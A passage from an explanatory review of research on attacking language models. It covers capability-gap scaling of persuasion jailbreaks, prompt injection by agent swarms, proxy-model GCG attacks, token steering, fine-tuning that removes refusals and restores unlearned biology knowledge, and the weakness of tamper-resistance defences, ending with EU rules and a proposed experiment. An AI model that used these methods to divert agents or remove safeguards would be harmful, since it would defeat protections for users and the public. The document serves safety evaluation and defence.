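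A curve fitted to results from the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted success against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were not part of the fit and were all more capable than every attacker. When the researchers repeated one of the methods on a second set of harmful requests, success rates were higher but depended on the capability gap in a similar way.

The three Llama-2 chat models and Llama-3-8B did not fit the trend, because they resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama-2 models refuse too many requests in general, including some harmless ones, and that Meta trained Llama-3-8B against attacks of this type. Later Llama models fit the trend.

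These exceptions show a weakness in using MMLU-Pro scores as a proxy for both the attacker's skill and the target's defences. Newer models tend to have both higher scores and more safety training, so part of the apparent effect of capability may be due to safety training, which developers rarely describe in enough detail to measure.

Attack success correlated more strongly with the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with its scores on science and engineering. This fits the idea that these attacks depend on persuasion, though a multiple-choice test measures persuasion only indirectly.

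With the attacker fixed, the judge's skill at judging answers had surprisingly little effect on the success rate over 25 attempts. A better judge helped only when the attacker had to pick a single prompt to send. An attacker with enough attempts can try all its prompts, so a weak attacker is limited by the quality of the prompts it can write.

### Current models and trained attackers

Tests on models from 2026 show that success also depends on the attacker's ability in a related task. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attacker tried to make the agent take an action that its user had not requested. Most of these actions were harmless in themselves, so the test measures whether a model can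 be diverted from its task, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Sixteen copies of the attacking model worked in teams and shared notes. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which they succeeded within 150 attempts.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
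| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The weaker Gemini models had no success attacking Gemini 4 Argon, while a second copy of Argon succeeded in 34 per cent of scenarios with 320 attempts. Every attacker succeeded against Kimi K3, a model with open weights, but Kimi K3 did at least as well as Gemini 3.8 Flash when attacking Gemini 4 Argon. A model can evidently be good at writing such attacks and bad at resisting them, so a single capability score cannot describe both abilities.

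Training can also make a model better at attacking than its general ability suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it play against defending models that were being trained at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the model found more successful prompt injections than human testers or GPT-5.5. However, its training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, so it is not an example of a guide that takes little computation to build.

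Training also helps smaller attackers. Kurakin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a small model, trained by trial and error, succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that such training also helped with goals the attacker had not practised. The curve from Panfilov and colleagues is therefore best read as describing untrained attackers. They expected poor transfer to limit the benefit of training, because attackers trained on one target had often done poorly against newer ones. Kurakin and colleagues are more positive about transfer, so it is unsettled how far trained attackers depart from the curve.

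### Prompts found on an imitation

An older approach uses a small model's gradients to find the prompt. An attacker without access to the target can run GCG on an open proxy model and hope that the resulting string of tokens also works on the target. GCG is the search that the DatologyAI researchers used to test their filter.

In *LoFT*, Shah, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried to make attacks succeed more often by training the proxy to imitate the target. They reasoned that the proxy only had to match the target's behaviour on requests similar to the harmful ones. They collected a target's answers to such requests, fine-tuned two Vicuna models on them, and ran the search on the fine-tuned models. Human raters then judged whether the target's answers to the attacks were really harmful. The table gives success rates in per cent.

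| Proxy had imitated | Claude | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.0 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Claude | 0.0 | 43.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The best proxies raised success by 39, 7 and 0.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude respectively, but none of them had imitated the model it worked best against. Imitating Claude worked best against both OpenAI models, and imitating GPT-4 made the attack on GPT-4 slightly weaker than no imitation did. Shah and colleagues suggest that Claude's data covered requests similar to the harmful ones more densely. The experiment is therefore better evidence for fine-tuning the proxy on suitable data than for the theory that the proxy must resemble its target.

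It also shows that an attack can fail even when the model doesn't refuse. With the proxy that had imitated GPT-4, GPT-4 didn't refuse 89.7 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent of attempts produced the harmful content. The string of tokens happened to include the word "football", and most of the replies were about football.

### What the small model has to get right

Llama-2-70b-Chat appears in both main studies and shows the contrast most clearly. It was one of the four models that resisted persuasion even by much more capable attackers, yet two 7B models that steered its probabilities raised the attack success rate against it from 0.2 to 99.2 per cent. The two studies scored success differently, but not by enough to explain the gap. The model resisted persuasion through how it responded to a prompt, and steering acts after it has read the prompt and computed its response.

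A persuader has to predict how the target will interpret a request. This gets harder as the target improves, because a more capable target can detect the purpose behind a disguise that would work on a weaker one. A steering model only has to distinguish a compliant answer from a refusal, token by token, and a 1.3B model can learn to do that from harmful examples. The target's greater knowledge does not help it resist steering, and makes its answers more harmful once it complies.

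*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found a similar pattern, with larger models more vulnerable to attacks that use gradients or output probabilities. The effect was weaker in OpenAI's GPT models, which the paper attributes to stronger safety training. The result for gpt-oss-120b also suggests that safety training can make steering harder, at least until an attacker improves the method.

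Data selection is closer to steering than to persuasion. The proxy only has to recognise examples that push a model towards compliance, because training on them changes the target directly. But the proxy's judgement affects the target's answers less directly than a steering model's does. A steering model corrects the target at every token of the answer, while the proxy selects the data once, before training, and has no further influence on what the target learns from it.

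## What the cases mean for safety testing of large models

The table sets the main cases side by side. The size ratio is the target's parameter count divided by the guide's.

| Guide and its task | Target | Size ratio | Change to the target | Result | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat picks 100 examples by hidden states | Llama-2-13b-Chat | 1.9 | Full fine-tuning | 71.8% attack success | Yes, 28.8% |
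| Llama-2-7b-Chat picks 100 examples by self-influence and length | Llama-2-70b-Chat | 10 | LoRA | Less safe, by an amount shown only in a chart | None reported |
| Qwen3-8B ranks examples by risk | Qwen3-32B | 4 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 28.9% for the top group, 2.0% for the bottom | No, but the five groups average 10.3% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B deletes a fifth of a dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | Fine-tuning on the rest | GCG success of 7.0%, down from 11.7% | Yes, 9.7% |
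| Two 7B models shift token probabilities | Llama-2-70b-Chat | 10 | None to the weights | Attack success up from 0.2% to 99.2% | Does not apply |
| Llama-3.1-8B writes prompts | A model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.60 | Varies | None | About 10% predicted | Does not apply |

In every case where researchers compared data chosen by the small model with randomly chosen data, the small model's choice had the larger effect. But Guan and colleagues report no such comparison for their attack, the only data attack across a tenfold difference in size. The two attacks that don't change the large model's weights have little in common, since a model that steers needs hardly any ability of its own and a model that writes prompts needs a lot. The cases also differ in model family, tuning method and amount of data, so the table cannot show how size alone changes the effect.

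### Testing a model after someone has changed it

Testing only the finished model doesn't show a developer how it will behave after fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much such a test can miss. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These methods try to remove a body of knowledge from a model, in this case biology with dangerous uses. Eight saved copies per method and one published model gave them 65 models to attack. Five of their eleven attacks searched for prompts, and the other six tampered with the model itself by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or disturbing its hidden states.

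The table gives the accuracy of the original model and the best copy from four of the methods on a multiple-choice test of the forbidden knowledge. Guessing scores 0.25.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
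| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps restored most of the knowledge that representation rerouting had appeared to remove. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that almost all of it was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

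TAR held out best, but its unlearning score shows the price. The score subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of forbidden knowledge, then divides by the largest loss of knowledge possible:

score = (drop in forbidden knowledge − drop in general ability) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For representation rerouting, this is (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.96. TAR lost nearly as much forbidden knowledge, but its general ability fell by 0.38, which gives (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45 = 0.09. The TAR model often had trouble producing fluent text, so its resistance has little practical use.

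Tampering is also useful for testing closed models, whose users can only send prompts. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks (LoRA and full fine-tuning) recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen, on 60 of the 65. A developer can therefore fine-tune its own closed model to get a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt attack might achieve. However, the 65 models aren't independent evidence, because all descend from one 8B model and most are successive copies from the same training runs. Che and colleagues also tested nine models with refusal training or with refusals removed. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a correlation between the two kinds of attack.

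### Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning

Some developers say their defences withstand tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous tests its developers had considered. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests behind TAR and RepNoise, an older defence that pushes a model's hidden states for harmful material towards random noise.

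A re-evaluation of two defences, TAR and RepNoise, started from the developers' own code and models and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In TAR's published results, accuracy on the forbidden biology questions was near guessing after two attacks and about 45 per cent after a third. In the repeats, the attacker's best run passed 60 per cent for all three attacks. The original RepNoise code had never shuffled the training data. With shuffling alone, the attacker's best run at two of the three learning rates left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one. An attacker can run the training again, so a defence that usually holds may still fail.

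Other small changes mattered too. A standard training program broke both defences more reliably than the developers' own programs had. LoRA largely defeated TAR, which TAR's developers had reported but given little weight in their claims. They had averaged results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, and such an average hides the one attack that works. The test could also mislead. An early version of TAR scored about 25 per cent on the biology questions in their usual format, but over 45 per cent when the researchers put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its full answers.

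One of the repeats trained RepNoise's published model, a defended version of Llama-2-7b-Chat, on the 100 harmless Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected with the original Llama-2-7b-Chat. This largely restored the defended model's willingness to answer harmful questions, so data chosen with an undefended model still worked on the defended one. However, this is an easy case of transfer because the two models are the same size and share an origin.

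Variation between seeds has continued to make defences hard to compare. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defence, BECON. In one setting, RepNoise's harmfulness after the attack was 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20 with three seeds, while BECON's stayed between 32.90 and 34.33. With the first seed alone, RepNoise looks more than three times as good, but averaged over all three, the two defences are nearly equal, at 32.68 and 33.43.

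### Developers' own tests before release

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading developers of open-weight models tested them thoroughly with the safeguards removed. A month later, OpenAI published such a test of gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In it, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out that developers usually report how often the released version of a model refuses harmful requests, although a determined attacker will modify that version.

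They first trained a near-final copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild adjustments to the training, the model kept its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods and assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. In biology, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one internal test and lower on the others. Outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, found the two about equal. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk in both fields, and the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

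This test measures what the model could do without refusals, on the assumption that they will disappear. For an open model that is the more important question, because its developer can't withdraw it later. But the test leaves out the harm from ordinary customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data and don't know that this has weakened its refusals. The comparison also becomes outdated, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with what was available in mid-2025, and methods for getting more out of a released model keep improving.

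Independent researchers have since made tampering tests easier to compare. In *TamperBench*, the 2026 benchmark whose strongest attacks broke all 21 models, Hossain and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data produced almost the same average harmfulness (0.82 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also tested two larger models, using LoRA and 64 harmful examples.

| Family | About 8B parameters | Larger model |
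|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32B) |
| Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70B) |

Here the small model's results predicted what would happen to the large one, and if anything understated it. The larger models were also tuned over fewer settings, 30 instead of 40. These figures come from openly harmful data, so they don't show whether harmless data chosen by a small model would carry over as well.

The benchmark tests accidental damage and deliberate attack separately. A defence called CRL lowered Llama-3-8B's average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious fine-tuning the average was 0.85 with or without it. CRL could still be worth having for a company whose customers mean well. Another defence, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 when training was short and only 2 per cent of the data was harmful, but it failed against a full-strength attack.

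Hossain and colleagues limited how much general ability a model could lose, which made a difference to the results. Without that limit, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning complied with requests but was of little use, because its score on MMLU-Pro had dropped from 59 to 18 per cent.

Fine-tuning tests also miss some attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler methods defeat defences built against fine-tuning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that users who run an open model themselves can manipulate prompts or hidden states with far fewer resources than training requires. The steering attack on Llama-2-70b-Chat was of this kind, and a test that only fine-tuned the model would have missed it.

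### What a small model can warn of

The results on data transfer suggest a first check that takes little compute. Before fine-tuning a large model on a new dataset, a developer can fine-tune a small one from the same family and see whether its refusals weaken. Weakened refusals are a good reason to examine the data more closely, but unchanged refusals are much weaker evidence that the data are safe, because models differ in which data harm them, and in the insecure-code experiment in *Follow the Gradient* one model's ranking reversed when the harmful answers came from another model.

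When the attack uses prompts, a small model's failure to break a larger one is even weaker evidence of safety, because the success rate on the curve fitted by Panfilov and colleagues falls steeply as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. A developer who kept the same red-teaming model for several generations would see the success rate fall even if the new models were no better defended against an equally capable attacker. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers, whom they represent by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, to become less successful in the same way. A report on such a test should therefore give the attacker's capability next to the success rate, and preferably include results for several attackers, so that readers can see whether the rate is still rising at the strongest one.

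Developers who fine-tune a model on harmless-looking data should test the trained model, because text filters passed nearly everything that the proxies selected. The result also depends on which data they test with. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the whole of Alpaca, its harmfulness score was 1.38, barely above the original model's 1.18. The whole of Dolly gave 1.61. Fine-tuning on just the 100 examples they selected from either dataset raised the score to about 3.5 or more. A developer who tested only a full dataset would have seen little harm and could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe to fine-tune.

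Tests should use the customer's own training settings where possible. When Guan and colleagues mixed a few selected examples into ordinary data, the damage was substantially greater with small batches, which people with little computing power tend to use. For a hosted service, the simplest policy is to give each model the same harmful requests before and after a customer's training, have a judge grade the answers for harm, and withhold the model if the score rises by more than the normal variation between runs. This requires a few hundred answers per customer. It would catch damage from any source, provided the test requests resemble those the training has made the model willing to answer. The experiments with lists and poems are a reason to make the requests in several formats.

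### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data. The law firm Freshfields adds that a modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for others.

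A small LoRA run is nowhere near either limit. Take 100 examples of 512 tokens each, ten passes, a 70B model and six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 512 × 100 × 10 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

The limit is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is roughly 155,000 times the compute used. If a 7B model first scores all of Dolly, the total rises to 5.3 × 10¹⁷, and the limit is still about 63,000 times higher. The rule measures compute, and removing refusals takes very little of it.

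The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this remains a case-by-case assessment, with the one-third figure as a presumption. In theory, a tiny run that made a very capable model dangerous could qualify. But the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, which it describes as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. Its guidelines do not bind the courts, and they interpret only the AI Act, so a modifier may still have duties under other laws.

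The original provider gets no such allowance. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any fine-tuning the provider does later, however small, counts as part of the same model's life. Providers of models with systemic risk must also carry out and document adversarial testing, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's summary does not specify whether adversarial testing has to include fine-tuning, but the evidence from Che and colleagues indicates that it should.

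These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In practice, then, the law makes the original developer responsible for foreseeing what fine-tuning will do, and mostly does not regulate the person who does it.

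### The missing experiment

None of the attacks in the table isolates the effect of the small model's judgement. An experiment to measure it would vary one thing at a time: the size of the scoring model, the size of the target, or the tuning method (LoRA or full fine-tuning). It should start with models from one family and add a second family later. For each target and tuning method, researchers would train on the four kinds of data proposed earlier for Llama-2-70b-Chat: a random set, a set matched to the proxy's choice in answer length and now also in format, the proxy's choice, and the target's own choice by the same scoring method.

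The results give a simple measure of how well the proxy stands in for the target. If N is the attack success rate after training on random data, P the rate with the proxy's choice and O the rate with the target's own choice, then

share recovered = (P − N) / (O − N)

Suppose that random data give 20 per cent, data selected using the proxy give 60 per cent, and data selected using the target itself give 70 per cent. The share recovered is (60 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.8, so the attacker keeps four-fifths of the gain from selecting data and never has to compute a gradient on the target.

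If the matched data give 50 per cent in the same case, length and format alone account for 30 points of the proxy's 40-point advantage. Replacing 20 with 50 in the formula gives (60 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.5, so the proxy would recover only half of what the target's gradients add beyond length and format. An attacker could then do most of the damage by collecting lists.

The share can exceed 1 or be negative, because the target's own choice is not always the best. He and colleagues' first gradient ranking did worse than random data on Dolly, even though the model had ranked the data for itself. The share also becomes useless when O and N are close. A standard deviation of 7 points over five runs, which is typical of He and colleagues' results, gives each average a standard error of about 3 points. In the invented case, the share is 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.08. If random data gave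 60 per cent, the proxy's choice 68 and the target's own 70, the share would still be 0.8, but its standard error would be about 0.39. Researchers should therefore publish the three rates along with the share, and draw a new random set for every run.

He and colleagues' test on Llama-2-13b-Chat lacks O, and Guan and colleagues' test on the 70B model lacks both N and O.

The experiment takes little enough computing to be practical. Each target would be tuned on five datasets: one chosen by each proxy (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), one chosen at random, one matched to a single proxy's choice, and one chosen by the target itself. With targets of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, both tuning methods and five runs of each combination, that makes 150 training runs. If each run makes ten passes through 100 examples of 512 tokens, training takes about 18 hours on one data-centre GPU at 125 trillion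 operations a second. Scoring Dolly with all five models adds about six hours. Memory is the harder requirement, because full fine-tuning of the 32B model needs about 512 gigabytes, or seven 80-gigabyte GPUs.

The learning rate needs more care because LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at different rates. The researchers could choose a rate for each target and method by how well the model learns an ordinary task, then use that rate for all five datasets. Choosing it by how much harm the proxy's examples do would favour the proxy. Trying ten rates for every run would still take fewer than 200 GPU-hours.

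Outsiders can train a closed model on random data, or on data selected with a proxy model, only while the company sells fine-tuning. They can never train it on data selected with the target model itself, because that requires the target's gradients. The company that owns the model can do all three.
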